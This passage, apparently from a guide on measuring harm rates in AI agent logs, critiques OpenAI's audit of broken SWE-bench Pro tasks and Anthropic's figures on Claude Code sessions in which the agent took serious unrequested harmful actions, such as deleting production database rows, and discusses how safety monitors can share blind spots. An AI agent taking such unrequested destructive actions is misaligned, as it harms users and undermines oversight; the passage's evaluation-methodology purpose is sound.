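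OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and only those received a detailed review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and software engineers found 249 (34.1%).

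OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken. That figure counts the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, so it has the same limitation as counting confirmed flags in the invented log. If 10% of the unflagged tasks were also broken, the rate would rise by about six percentage points, about the same as the gap between the two groups of reviewers.

### Anthropic's comparison of approval modes

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user to approve individual actions or use "auto mode", in which an automated check blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

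These percentages describe only sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded the harm. The post doesn't give the number of sessions or the share flagged in each mode.

The missing flag rates could reverse the comparison. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Manual mode would then have 63 harmful flagged sessions and auto mode would have 72. Auto mode would lose its reported advantage if its sessions were flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual sessions.

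Harm outside the flagged sessions matters too. If the safety pipeline and auto mode's check tend to miss the same dangerous actions, the harm that auto mode lets through would be less likely to appear in the data. Users also choose their mode, so users in the two modes may do different kinds of work.

Errors by the grading model are less likely to explain the gap if they are equally common in both modes. If the model wrongly marked 2% of harmless sessions as harmful and caught 90% of harmful ones, the corrected rates would be 4.9% and 0.5%, a larger ratio than the reported one. We can't judge sampling error without the number of sessions in each group. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap with 1,000 sessions per group, but a plausible one with 100.

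The post includes a separate experiment that doesn't depend on flagged sessions. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment and replaced one of each tester's approval requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. This is strong evidence that auto mode catches obvious dangers more often than people who click through approval requests. The experiment doesn't measure how often auto mode or manual approval leads to harm in real use, because the researchers inserted the dangerous commands.

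To support a claim about all sessions, Anthropic would need the number of total and flagged sessions in each mode, and reviews of a random sample of unflagged sessions from both.

### Choosing and reporting a method

| Situation | Suitable method | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can check every kind of action | Stratified random audit with weights | Enough reviews of unflagged actions |
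| The judge has scored the log, and a random audit exists | Regression estimator | The same judge version scored every action |
| Reviewers checked only flagged actions | Report a lower limit | None for the limit itself; random unflagged reviews to go further |
| A small group has few reviews | Combine its reviews with a model's prediction | The group resembles those that trained the model |
| Some actions can't be reviewed | Bounds and a sensitivity analysis | A defensible limit on how different they are |
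| A new log has no labels | Correct the flag rate with old error rates, as a provisional figure | The false positive rate hasn't changed |
| The team needs a daily trend | Measured rate from a fixed judge | Regular checks on old and new labeled actions |
| The team is comparing two agents | A separate audit correction for each | Labels for both agents |
| The team must show that harm is below a ceiling | Random unflagged reviews and an upper limit | A number of reviews chosen in advance, or a confidence sequence |

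A report of a harm rate should disclose:

- the actions, period and definition of harm it covers, and whether the rate is per action, session or view
- how the team selected actions for review, with the audit probability in each stratum
- the number of reviewed and harmful actions in each stratum, such as 80 of 200 and 2 of 800
- the share of actions whose outcomes a model predicted, and when and on what data the team fitted the model
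- the versions of the judge and the policy, and any change in either during the period
- how many selected actions have no verdict, and which strata they belong to
- how the team checked its reviewers, and how often they were wrong
- the interval, how the team calculated it, and how many times the team looked at the results before stopping
- how common missed harm would have to be to change the decision, and whether the reviews rule that out
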